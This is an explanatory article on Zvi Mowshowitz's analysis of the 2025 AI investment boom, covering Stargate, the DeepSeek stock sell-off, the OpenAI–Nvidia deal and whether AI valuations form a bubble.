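# Zvi Mowshowitz on the AI investment boom and the claims that it is a bubble

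## Stargate and the DeepSeek sell-off, January 2025

Since about 2023, a few technology companies have spent fast-growing sums on artificial intelligence, mostly on data centers and the chips and electricity they need. Critics call the boom a bubble. Some mean that share prices will crash, others that no plausible future profits could justify those prices. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer whose newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* covers AI, has tracked this spending since the first big announcement of 2025 and has argued with the critics for much of that time.

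He came to the subject from gambling and trading. In *Bet on it*, an interview with Patrick McKenzie, he recounts about ten years of playing and writing about the card game Magic: The Gathering for a living, then professional sports betting, a failed medical startup, a job at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and a year or so of trading cryptocurrency. He told McKenzie that a good bettor may look at a hundred markets, find nothing in 97 of them and bet on the one big mistake. He has also worried since about 2007 that AI could wipe out humanity. In his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he agrees with the title's claim about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) if anyone builds it under present conditions, though he would put "probably" before "dies."

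Capital spending is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power supply. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and a frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Builders measure the largest data center projects in gigawatts, or billions of watts of electricity. In a later announcement, *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle*, OpenAI equated a $500 billion program with 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion a gigawatt. It expected a little over 5 gigawatts to run more than 2 million chips, or roughly 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the supporting equipment.

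Whether such spending makes sense depends on net present value, which is what a stream of future cash is worth today. A sum C that arrives in t years is worth C/(1+r)^t now, where r is the yearly return an investor could expect elsewhere at similar risk. At 10%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today. AI companies expect most of their profits to come late, so a modest change in investors' beliefs about those years can change a valuation greatly. A cruder measure is the price-to-earnings ratio, a company's market value divided by its yearly profit. A company worth $3 trillion that earns $100 billion a year has a ratio of 30. The "forward" ratio uses next year's expected profit instead. Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people in every area. They matter more to Mowshowitz than the financial terms do, because more compute may shorten them.

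### What Stargate promised

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day in office. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle stood beside him. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate was a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion "immediately." SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX were to provide the first equity. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations.

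Stargate's funding was private. Nolan (2025) explained in *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* that Trump promised emergency declarations to help get the infrastructure built. Gerut (2025) reported in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* that work had already begun on about ten data centers in Texas, each of half a million square feet.

In *Stargate AI-1* (2025), Mowshowitz first pointed out that Stargate said it "intends" to invest $500 billion, which does not mean it has the money or has promised to spend it. Elon Musk responded to the announcement more bluntly, saying that SoftBank had "well under $10 billion secured." Altman said Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the Texas site. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was asked on television whether the money existed, he said only that he was good for his own $80 billion.

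Mowshowitz distinguished SoftBank's own funds from the combined funds of the companies around the project, which this quarrel had confused. Together, those companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, could certainly find the money. But SoftBank had to provide it, and a building site in Texas didn't prove that SoftBank had it. He presumed that SoftBank planned to raise the money, fully expected to succeed, and would use the announcement to help. If so, the press conference was partly a sales pitch to future lenders and shareholders.

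Mowshowitz was also unimpressed by Stargate's size, $500 billion over four years. Microsoft was spending $80 billion a year on data centers, which makes $400 billion over five years, and he expected that total to pass $500 billion as the yearly figure rose. Over four years, Microsoft's current rate gives only $320 billion, so the comparison slightly favors his point, but one established company was still already spending on a similar scale. A commentator he quoted found a $500 billion project due by 2029 entirely consistent with projections from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, of how far developers could scale up training through 2030. Mowshowitz did think the sum was large for a single customer, whereas Microsoft's data centers serve everyone who rents them.

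### The valuation puzzle

OpenAI had recently raised money at a valuation that Mowshowitz put at about $170 billion, so it was not obvious why anyone would build $500 billion of equipment for the company.

The two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because a supplier can earn more than its customer. Mowshowitz compared this to a gold rush in which OpenAI digs for gold and barely recovers its costs while Stargate gets rich selling pickaxes, but he found that an odd way to divide the profits. OpenAI was losing money because it spent heavily on improving its models and did not yet sell enough access to them to cover that spending. If it succeeded, more customers would help spread those costs, and its margins should improve. Anyone who took Stargate seriously therefore had trouble believing that OpenAI was worth only a fraction of $500 billion.

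His explanation was that $170 billion was the price of only part of OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the investment terms capped outsiders' returns. Any gains above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, and nobody could buy a share in them.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that OpenAI's future cash is worth $10 trillion today and a 90% chance that it is worth $100 billion. The whole enterprise then has an expected value of $1,090 billion. If investors' claims stop at $500 billion, their part is worth only $140 billion (a tenth of $500 billion plus nine tenths of $100 billion), and the nonprofit holds the other $950 billion. Investors could sensibly pay $140 billion for their part, but that price would reveal very little about the value of the whole. At the time, OpenAI wanted to become an ordinary for-profit company. If the nonprofit did hold most of the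 value, moving it to shareholders without full payment would be, in Mowshowitz's words, "in the running for the largest theft in the history of the world."

The argument is clever, but I doubt it was needed. Investors had set the $170 billion price before the announcement, and Mowshowitz himself said that nobody had yet committed the $500 billion. If the likely spending was much smaller, the gap was too. His explanation also depends on a real chance of enormous profits, which he weights heavily. A reader who thinks such profits very unlikely will find little hidden value in the nonprofit.

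### Permission to build

Several commentators wondered what Trump had to do with a privately funded project that was already under construction. Mowshowitz gave Trump more credit than most of them did. He argued that building AI infrastructure in America requires demand, money and permission. The demand already existed, and the money was there or "at least check in the mail," but permission had been missing and might now be granted.

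He pointed to executive orders that he said exempted power plants and transmission lines from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. These studies can take years. Mowshowitz had long been interested in the law and had founded a small think tank, Balsa Research, that campaigns to reform it.

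The orders Trump signed on January 20 did less than that. In *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), he gave the chairman of the White House Council on Environmental Quality 30 days to issue new guidance on NEPA and propose rescinding the council's NEPA regulations. He also told agencies to eliminate permitting delays. NEPA itself stayed in force because a president cannot repeal a statute by order.

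The companion order, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), directs agencies to use any lawful emergency powers they have to speed up energy projects, but it has no NEPA exemption either. Its definition of energy includes oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and geothermal heat but not wind or solar. It mentions transmission lines only in its definition of "generation," and the trade publication RTO Insider also noted this omission in *What is and isn't in Trump's National Energy Emergency Order*.

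Mowshowitz was more accurate about the direction of policy. The council removed its regulations through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final one in January 2026, according to its own record of the rulemaking. But contractors were already working on the Texas buildings less than two days after Trump took office, so those buildings already had whatever permission they needed. His argument can apply only to projects at later sites that need some federal approval.

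Mowshowitz also credited Trump with persuading Son to offer more. Son said at the White House that he had offered $100 billion the month before, that Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and that he had now come back with $500 billion. Mowshowitz believed the story, called it excellent handling of a man who likes to think big, and thought it had plausibly brought in a lot of investment. But if he was right about SoftBank's finances, Trump had so far increased only the amount Son intended to invest.

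Mowshowitz found none of this encouraging. Altman had once argued for building advanced AI early to avoid a "compute overhang," a stock of idle processing power that would let a later system advance suddenly, but he was now building that stock himself. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its compute to safety research, and Fortune reported in 2024 that it never did. Mowshowitz expected far less than 20% of Stargate's compute to go to safety. With $500 billion planned for the project, and with even Anthropic, a lab that presents itself as careful, talking about beating China, he saw people rushing to build minds more capable than their own with "essentially zero margin" for mistakes. He still had hope, "in a technical sense," that solutions existed.

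### The DeepSeek sell-off

He had also named the Chinese lab DeepSeek as a source of pressure in that post. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, had released a language model called V3 in December 2024. On January 20, the day before the Stargate announcement, it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. Anyone could download both models. The stock market barely reacted for a week. Then, over the weekend, DeepSeek's phone app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart, and investors sold off stocks on Monday, January 27.

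Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, fell 16.86% and lost $589 billion in market value, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). No company had ever lost so much in a day. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was $279 billion, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Oracle, which had gained 7% on the day of the Stargate announcement, lost 14%. Power companies also fell, with Constellation Energy down 20% and Vistra down more than a quarter by mid-afternoon, according to McKenna's (2025) *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*.

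Much of the alarm came from the claim that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model for about $5.5 million. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, explains the figure in *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips for about two months, or 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

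In *DeepSeek* (2025), a post published two days after the crash, Mowshowitz listed what the figure of under $6 million leaves out. It is a rental price, but DeepSeek used its own cluster, which it had to buy and assemble. It covers the training run for V3 but not the further computing that turned V3 into R1. It also omits the engineers, the data and the earlier research. One person he quoted gave a price of $25,000 for a chip closely related to those DeepSeek used. At that price, the cluster's 2,048 chips alone would cost about $51 million. McKenna had compared the figure of under $6 million with the reported cost of developing OpenAI's o1, which is the confusion Mowshowitz was complaining about.

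He did not deny that DeepSeek had done something remarkable. Lee estimated that Meta had used about ten times as much computing power to train a model that was not obviously better. The dispute was over how such efficiency affects a company that sells chips.

Mowshowitz thought that greater efficiency should raise demand for computing. He cited the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. Whether they do depends on how strongly they respond to price. If an AI model needs a tenth of the computing to produce an answer, total demand for computing doubles if people ask for twenty times as many answers, but halves if they ask for only five times as many.

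He expected the first case partly because DeepSeek had published its methods, so American labs could copy them and apply them with far more chips. Reasoning models also use compute every time they answer, and they tend to answer better the longer they run. Analysts at Cantor made a similar argument to clients on the day of the crash, and Morgan Stanley's contacts in the industry reported no change in their plans to buy chips.

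If AI is close to the limit of its usefulness, as it may be, cheaper models would just do the same jobs on fewer chips. Mowshowitz conceded on the Monday that someone who believed AI was near that limit could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion about Nvidia. He didn't believe it, and he bought more Nvidia shares that day, so he had a financial stake in his argument.

He also argued, less convincingly, that since news of AI "hitting a wall" would surely have sent Nvidia down, news of the opposite kind should not have done so too. But the opposite of "AI is cheaper to build than we thought" is that it is more expensive, not that progress has stalled. A chip seller could plausibly suffer both from a stall in progress and from a sudden fall in the number of chips that progress requires.

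Lee agreed that cheap models were no threat to Nvidia, but concluded that DeepSeek had not caused the fall. R1 had already been out for a week. Later that Monday, Trump announced plans for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures Nvidia's. Lee suspected that someone had tipped off traders about the tariffs, though he said he could not prove it. He noted that Nvidia and TSMC did not drop again after the announcement, as though the news were already in the price.

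Mowshowitz was fairly confident that he was wrong. Investors already knew something of the tariff threat, which was probably a bluff and in any case not worth 17% of Nvidia. And on Tuesday, with the threat still standing, the shares rose 8.8%. (He called this getting half the losses back. It was closer to 43%.)

The pattern of losses supports him better than either of those points. A tariff on Taiwanese chips should hurt TSMC and its customers most. But by Lee's own figures, TSMC fell 12% and AMD, a TSMC customer, fell 6%, while Vistra, which sells electricity, fell much further than either. Apple, which also depends on TSMC, rose 3.2%. Investors seem to have decided that AI would need fewer data centers and less power.

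The week's delay is harder to explain, because nothing important about R1 except its popularity became public between January 20 and January 27. Mowshowitz attributed part of the fall to "narrative and vibes," and in October 2025 he cited the episode as evidence that AI stocks can crash for no good reason. The labs reached the same conclusion about chips as Mowshowitz. Altman congratulated DeepSeek, said compute was more important than ever, and promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. Mowshowitz took that to mean OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions.

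## The OpenAI and Nvidia deals of September 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people decided that AI had stopped improving much. In *GPT-5* (2025), Mowshowitz argued that a grand name and a botched launch had made them underrate the model, just as a misleading cost figure and a popular app had made people overrate R1 in January. The software that decides which version of the model should answer was broken at first. Many people judged GPT-5 by its fast version when they should have tried the slower GPT-5-Thinking, which he considered the best of its class. OpenAI had also released several improved models since GPT-4, so the final step to GPT-5 looked small.

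Mowshowitz worried most about the reaction in Washington. People there who barely used AI were already asking Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure." Officials who believed this might stop preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, and might loosen the export controls that limit sales of advanced American chips to China. Yet he also wrote that the Trump administration had settled on its course months earlier and that the launch "changes nothing," which would make GPT-5 only a new excuse for a policy officials already wanted.

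Altman gave a more practical reason for the small step. He said OpenAI could have built another giant model but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would want to use it, so the company made one that was cheaper to run. A month later, OpenAI announced two plans that would ease the shortage if they were funded.

### The terms

OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent on September 22. According to OpenAI's announcement of the partnership (2025), OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, beginning in the second half of 2026. Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" progressively as OpenAI deploys each gigawatt. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the project would take as many as 5 million chips, about as many as Nvidia would ship in 2025.

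In *OpenAI Shows Us The Money* (2025), Mowshowitz noticed the soft wording, as he had with Stargate. The companies had not finalized the details, he wrote, "which means the deal isn't done." Nellis (2025) reported in *More questions than answers in Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal* that even the first $10 billion depended on a definitive agreement, and that neither company had given a timeframe for the rest. The caution was justified, since Nvidia was backing away from the $100 billion by early 2026, as Marcus noted in *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent?* (2026).

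On September 23, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five new Stargate sites: two in Texas, one in New Mexico, one in Ohio and one in the Midwest, later identified as Wisconsin. OpenAI said in its announcement (2025) that Stargate now had nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Those totals also include the original campus in Abilene, Texas, and projects with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Mowshowitz left CoreWeave out. He also wrote that the partners claimed to be on track to "complete" their $500 billion commitment by the end of 2025, but they had claimed only to be on a path to "securing" it, with most of the building still to come. He cited a Wall Street Journal description of the full plan as a $1 trillion buildout. Two separate 10-gigawatt programs would cost that much at $50 billion a gigawatt.

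### The circular deal charge

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Critics immediately called the Nvidia letter circular, and within weeks people who thought AI was a bubble were citing such deals as some of their main evidence.

Mowshowitz quoted an estimate from New Street Research that OpenAI would spend $35 on Nvidia chips for every $10 that Nvidia invested. "Nice work if you can get it," he wrote. The ratio matches figures that Huang had given in August. According to Nellis, Huang put the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, including $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia was offering about $10 billion per gigawatt. For each gigawatt, OpenAI must therefore find another $25 billion for Nvidia's equipment and $15 billion for buildings, power and other costs. Over 10 gigawatts, that comes to about $400 billion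 from sources other than Nvidia.

Mowshowitz quoted the commentator Andrew Cote on how a circular deal might inflate Nvidia's share price. A dollar of cash on Nvidia's balance sheet is worth a dollar. If Nvidia gives that dollar to a customer who spends it on chips, it comes back as revenue. At a net margin of 50%, Nvidia earns 50 cents of profit, which adds $25 to its market value at a price-to-earnings ratio of 50.

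Mowshowitz replied that you do have to watch out for multiplying profits by a fixed ratio, but that "the stock market is smarter than that." Investors pay 50 times a year's profit when they expect the profit to recur and grow, but 50 cents earned once is worth only 50 cents. Cote's calculation, applied to the whole program, would turn $350 billion of chip sales into $8.75 trillion of market value, about twice what Nvidia was worth. Nvidia's shares rose about 4.5% on the news, which added a little under $200 billion to its market value. A single day's move is weak evidence, but the gain was close to the $175 billion that Nvidia would earn on those sales at Cote's margin, and far below 50 times that amount.

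The circularity can still distort Nvidia's accounts. Suppose that Nvidia pays $10 for OpenAI shares and OpenAI spends only that $10 on chips, which cost Nvidia $5 to make and sell. Nvidia reports $5 of profit, yet it has $5 less cash than before, and whether it has gained anything depends on what the OpenAI shares are worth. With New Street's ratio the picture is better. Nvidia spends $10 on shares and $17.50 on the chips and collects $35, so it comes out $7.50 ahead even if the shares turn out to be worthless. Mowshowitz's description of the deal as "a clear win-win agreement" for the two companies holds up on those terms, as long as somebody provides the other $25. (He named the losers as the other AI labs, Microsoft and "humanity's chances of survival.")

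He also quoted a passage that others had brought into the argument, from the investor Paul Graham's essay *What Happened to Yahoo* (2010). In it, Graham describes Yahoo in 1998, when he worked there. Yahoo's growing revenue got investors excited about the internet, so they put money into startups. The startups spent it on Yahoo ads, which raised Yahoo's revenue further and made investors more excited. Graham called this "a de facto Ponzi scheme."

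Mowshowitz answered that "this is not that," and went on to argue that the arrangement was win-win. A reader asked in the comments, "how exactly do we know that this is not that?" The question was fair, because Yahoo's arrangement with the startups was also win-win. Yahoo got revenue and the startups got traffic, but the revenue depended on investors staying excited. To show that OpenAI's purchases are different, Mowshowitz would have to show that OpenAI's own customers will eventually pay for the chips, which he did not try to do here.

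The economics writer Noah Smith made a better case for the same conclusion in an October essay that Asia Times republished. He distinguished round-tripping, in which two companies buy from each other to inflate their sales, from vendor finance, in which a seller such as General Motors lends customers the money to buy its cars. He saw nothing wrong with such loans, because people want the cars. Smith considered Nvidia's deal closer to vendor finance because payment for chips flows one way and OpenAI needs the chips to run its business. He also cited evidence of demand from outside the circular deals, including a rise in Anthropic's annualized revenue from $1 billion to $5 billion in under six months.

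That answers the accusation of fake sales but not the question of the $400 billion. Kahn (2025) explained in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* that startups building data centers had often borrowed at rates as high as 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, and that Nvidia's backing lowered their rates. One analyst compared it to asking your parents to co-sign your mortgage. In this respect the likeness to Yahoo is closer than Mowshowitz allowed, because Nvidia's involvement reassures outside lenders and much of what they lend then goes to Nvidia.

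Some of Nvidia's smaller deals look worse than the one he defended. Nvidia agreed to pay Lambda, another company that rents out computing power, $1.3 billion over four years for the use of about 10,000 Nvidia chips, which Lambda had bought with loans secured on the chips themselves. The rent comes to about $130,000 per chip, while Kahn puts the price of an Nvidia H100 at about $30,000. Rent also covers power, buildings and staff, and Lambda's chips may be more expensive models, but this deal is much harder to explain as a seller helping a customer to buy. Kahn thought, however, that such financing accounted for a fairly small share of Nvidia's revenue. The loans that Cisco and Nortel made to their customers passed 10% of annual revenue just before the telecom crash of 2001. A single $10 billion payment to OpenAI would equal about 8% of Nvidia's revenue in its previous financial year.

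### Who bears the risk

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz often quotes, also called the arrangement "revenue round-tripping." He thought it would work well if the boom continued but could unravel quickly if AI was a bubble. He was more concerned that the American economy was becoming "a leveraged bet on AGI happening," with Nvidia alone making up 7% of the stock market. A leveraged bet uses borrowed money, which magnifies both gains and losses.

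Mowshowitz replied that Nvidia was betting on AI "in a safe fashion," because it was reinvesting profits and not borrowing. If AI valuations collapsed, he argued, Nvidia's shares would fall roughly in proportion, but it would remain a great company. Nvidia already depended on AI for almost all its revenue, and if OpenAI failed, it would lose a major customer and its investment together. Nvidia might pay in cash, but Smith still counted this as leverage, since it could have used that cash for something else. Kahn saw another risk in the plan for Nvidia to lease chips to OpenAI instead of selling them, because Nvidia would bear the depreciation and could end up holding chips that nobody wanted.

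Mowshowitz is right that a company with little debt is hard to bankrupt, but expecting Nvidia to fall "in proportion" is too hopeful, because it would lose sales, shares and leased equipment in the same crash. He also answered a question about the economy with a point about Nvidia. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management told Fortune in November that Nvidia's customers had the excessive debt, and that Nvidia was enabling weaker ones to take on more. Smith saw one real benefit in a stronger OpenAI, which would make Nvidia less dependent on each of the four customers that together provided more than half its revenue in early 2025.

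### Bigger training runs and superintelligence

Mowshowitz thought the most important thing about the money was what OpenAI could train with it. He expected that physical limits probably would not constrain training runs, and that developers would decide how much compute to use based on what made economic sense, given the other uses for the same chips. Wildeford thought 10 gigawatts might allow models 20 to 100 times larger than GPT-5. He had expected the full cluster to be running around 2027 or 2028 but later withdrew that forecast.

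Even with "no physical cap," an economic limit remains. According to Altman, OpenAI held back from a giant model in August because it had too few chips to serve it. More chips ease that limit, but serving hundreds of millions of users will take up many of them, leaving less capacity for training. The planned sites are also spread over several states, so a 10-gigawatt program does not by itself make a 10-gigawatt training run possible. Mowshowitz gave no new date for superintelligence. In August he had said "soon" could plausibly mean two to ten years and had allowed that progress might stall first.

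Mowshowitz wrote that the "prize is superintelligence," not a share of the market in AI output. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had described the AI race as a contest for market share. Mowshowitz quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who said that the people who controlled Meta, Microsoft and Google believed they were racing to create a "Digital God" and were not thinking about return on investment. Larry Page, a founder of Google, had reportedly told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said the week before that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate," but that the greater risk was to prepare for superintelligence in five years and find it possible in three.

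Baker's story about Page is secondhand, and Zuckerberg uses the word "superintelligence" loosely. Mowshowitz complained that week about Meta using it to market smart glasses. Zuckerberg also talked about new products and value creation, so he evidently hoped superintelligence would win customers too. Still, companies do not usually tell shareholders that wasting $200 billion would be acceptable, and the remark fits the size of their spending. If the founders would spend this much whatever the return, their spending gives investors poor evidence that the return will be good.

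### Nvidia the investment and Nvidia the lobbyist

Mowshowitz, who had added to his Nvidia shares during the January sell-off, now disclosed that he was "overweight Nvidia," meaning that he held more of it than a market-tracking portfolio would. He said that he had been overweight for a while, that it had been quite profitable, and that his only regret was not buying far sooner.

Mowshowitz thought Wall Street had long been silly about Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal had asked whether the company had too much money, since analysts expected it to generate about $165 billion a year in spare cash by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz answered that Nvidia could return cash to shareholders, as it had by buying back $50 billion of its own shares in the past year, or invest in private companies that ordinary shareholders could not buy into. The newspaper also reported that Nvidia was beating revenue forecasts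 by less than it used to. He thought that when a company keeps beating forecasts, the forecasts are bad, and that these were at least improving.

One of his readers raised a harder problem. Much of Nvidia's advantage lies in the software that programmers use to run its chips. If AI soon becomes good enough to write such software, a competitor might reproduce it for perhaps $1 billion of compute, which is little compared with Nvidia's value of over $4 trillion. The competitor would still need good chips and a factory to make them, but anyone who expects AI to advance as fast as Mowshowitz does should expect Nvidia's software advantage to erode.

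Mowshowitz criticized Nvidia's politics even though he owned its stock. In *AI #132 Part 2*, from early September, he accused the government of "maximizing Nvidia's share price" and saw essentially no difference on AI between Sacks and a paid Nvidia lobbyist. He was describing Sacks's positions and gave no evidence of payment. They disagreed about selling chips to China. Sacks wanted American chips to dominate the world market, while Mowshowitz thought what mattered was who owned and used the compute, regardless of who made it. He believed Chinese labs would build better models with Nvidia's chips than with Huawei's, and he wanted strict export controls even though they would reduce Nvidia's sales. He also argued that it was harder to claim Nvidia would run out of Western customers when a single American project needed a full year of its output.

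Mowshowitz feared the Nvidia deal would make OpenAI quieter on both chip exports and AI risk. OpenAI already depended on Nvidia for chips and might not want to anger it. Wildeford thought this probably explained why OpenAI said much less than Anthropic about export controls, even though the controls would hurt its Chinese rivals. Mowshowitz speculated that Altman might have agreed to political terms as part of the deal, or that Nvidia might get a seat on OpenAI's board. He had no evidence of either, and a person close to OpenAI told Nellis that Nvidia would receive no voting power.

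He also gave reasons for hope. Nvidia may already have had as much influence over OpenAI as it could get, in which case a firm contract for chips would reduce that influence. A large stake in OpenAI would also give Nvidia a reason to care about OpenAI's success against Chinese competitors. The $100 billion was about 2.3% of Nvidia's market value, and he thought that share could soon pass 5%.

The stake would give Nvidia a small incentive to turn down chip sales to China that hurt OpenAI. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion, $100 billion of new shares would amount to about a sixth of the company, or less if Nvidia bought some of them later at higher prices. Nvidia would keep all the profit on a chip sold to China but bear only about a sixth of OpenAI's loss, so it would gain by turning down the sale only if OpenAI stood to lose more than about $6 for each dollar of Nvidia's profit.

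## His answer to the bubble claims of October 2025

Within a month of the Nvidia announcement, bankers, executives and journalists were calling AI a bubble. Mowshowitz answered them in October in a post, *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2025). He granted that share prices might fall a long way, but argued that they still reflected what AI companies could plausibly earn.

### The case for a bubble

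The journalist Derek Thompson (2025) had found the bubble case convincing, then grew uneasy because everyone else seemed convinced too. In *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*, he set out to give the best counterarguments he had heard, but he began with five warning signs drawn from an interview with the investor Paul Kedrosky:

- Investors were paying high prices for companies with no clear path to profit. Thinking Machines, a startup without a product, had raised $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation.
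- Companies were spending as much every ten months as the whole Apollo program cost, after inflation. Oracle's shares had jumped 25% after OpenAI promised it $60 billion a year, which OpenAI did not yet earn.
- Spending on AI data centers in 2025 was about $400 billion, against AI revenue of about $60 billion. That is a ratio of six or seven to one, compared with about four for telecom companies in the dot-com years and two for the railroads of the 1870s.
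- Technology companies spread the cost of chips over five years, though most analysts expected them to need new ones in two or three. Many were also moving data center costs off their balance sheets.
- AI companies were investing in one another and buying from one another.

George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank was more worried about the economy. In *The AI boom is unsustainable unless tech spending goes 'parabolic'*, Edwards (2025) quotes him telling clients that America would be in or near a recession without technology spending. He thought it highly unlikely that this spending would "remain parabolic," as it would have to if it were to keep adding to growth, since spending adds to growth only when it rises. If companies spend $300 billion one year and $400 billion the next, the extra $100 billion adds to growth. If they spend $400 billion again the year after, that adds nothing more.

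Mowshowitz accepted this warning except for the word "bubble," and wrote that AI was responsible for "essentially all economic growth." That claim is too strong, because many of the chips come from Taiwan and economists subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Even Kedrosky, who is certain that AI is a bubble, put AI's share of American growth at 50% to 80% when he spoke to Thompson (2026) in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*.

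Professional investors were also nervous. Quartz reported that 54% of the fund managers polled by Bank of America in October thought technology stocks were overvalued. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* makes a stronger claim, that 54% thought AI stocks were in a bubble and 38% did not. Fortune (2025) reported that in the bank's November survey, investors said for the first time in two decades that companies were overinvesting. In *AI #143*, Mowshowitz passed on a comment from Conor Sen that the managers were most optimistic about the stocks that received the spending.

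### Two meanings of "bubble"

Mowshowitz complained that people often call something a bubble whenever its price falls, so he asked two separate questions. The first was whether the Nasdaq, an American share index full of technology companies, would fall 20% and stay down for six months. He put the chance of this within the next few years "on the order of 25%", including falls that hit the whole market. He then asked whether prices already exceeded any plausible net present value of future profits, as in the dot-com boom of 2000, and answered no.

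His 25% estimate is close to what the stock market's past record would suggest. By his own count, the wider market had fallen that far about five times in 50 years, most recently in 2022. If the chance of such a fall is 10% each year, the chance of at least one in three years is 27% (1 − 0.9³). It is 19% over two years and 41% over five, and "the next few years" could mean any of these. If he meant three, his estimate includes no extra risk from AI. It may even be low, because the Nasdaq tends to swing more than the wider market.

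*If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* gives a far gloomier forecast, with a probability of at least 80%, and later at least 90%, that AI stocks will crash and AI investment will fall sharply within five years. Both declines have to last only three months, and AI stocks can crash without the whole Nasdaq falling 20%. Those differences explain some of the gap between the forecasts, but hardly all of it, since this one also requires investment to fall.

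Mowshowitz argued that a crash would be possible even if investors had priced AI correctly. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of proving to be worth five times its current price, after allowing for the return that investors normally require. That chance accounts for half of the current price (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). The other 90% of cases must account for the other half, so in those cases the company is worth 56% of its current price on average (0.5 / 0.9). Investors would therefore have a 90% chance of a outcome in which they lose about 44% on average, and people would then say that a bubble had burst, even though the original price was correct.

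He compared this to Bitcoin, which some people buy because it has a small chance of becoming "digital gold." Anyone confident that Bitcoin would not crash should buy all they can. Likewise, anyone who confidently says that AI is not a bubble, meaning that no fall is coming, is also saying that investors are badly underpricing it and will go on doing so.

The loss in the example has no set date. Investors might give up on the enormous gains next year or over two decades, so a high chance of an eventual fall is compatible with only a 25% chance of one in the next few years. Mowshowitz listed several possible triggers, including slower progress than investors expected, a political movement against AI and a war over Taiwan. A fall could also happen for no good reason, as he believed it had in the DeepSeek sell-off. He thought people might well say the bubble had burst and then watch AI transform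 the economy anyway.

His "no" on valuations is harder to test, because anyone who believes there is a small chance of enormous profits can defend almost any price, including many that people paid in 2000. His view of superintelligence also makes those profits harder to value, since he thinks the AI that produced the largest ones would probably kill the shareholders. His answer therefore depends on what he could show about the companies themselves.

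### Revenue and prices

Mowshowitz expected some AI investors to lose money. Many startups sell products that OpenAI or another frontier lab could soon make redundant, and he thought these companies would do badly as a group. He still would not have bet against all of them, because a single huge success could ruin the bet. He pointed out that someone who bought a range of technology stocks at the dot-com peak still got Amazon.

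He preferred the labs and their suppliers, including Nvidia, whose shares he owned. He wrote that these investments were no longer "free money" and that a buyer now needed actual beliefs about the future. But the labs and their suppliers also depend on the startups to some extent. Startups pay the labs for access to models, often with investors' money, and the labs spend what they receive on chips. The labs may still gain if startups fail because the labs have taken their customers, but if startups fail because nobody wants their products, both the labs and their suppliers lose revenue.

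Thompson had noted that AI revenue needed to grow by 100% to 200% a year, and that it was growing even faster. Mowshowitz found this reassuring, but much depends on how long that growth must continue. Edwards reports that the consultants Bain & Co. estimated that paying for the computing needed by 2030 would take $2 trillion of revenue a year, $800 billion more than Bain thought the world would have. Starting from $60 billion in 2025, AI revenue would have to double every year for five years to reach about $2 trillion.

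Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's own projections were deliberately low. In his view, the company needed figures good enough to attract lenders, but if it published what it really expected, nobody would believe it, and investors might sue if it fell short. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to "blow the projections out of the water." He gave no evidence that OpenAI had higher figures in private, and companies raising money usually have reason to exaggerate. His forecast of high revenue doesn't depend on this theory, because he bases it on what he expects AI to be able to do.

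Mowshowitz thought share prices looked only somewhat high. A commentator he quoted gave a forward price-to-earnings ratio of 28, and Mowshowitz asked whether that was frightening with growth in the 20% range. If profits grew 20% a year for five years and the price stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 11. Such valuations are very different from those of dot-com companies that had no profits. This is his best evidence on valuation, but it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares were not publicly traded.

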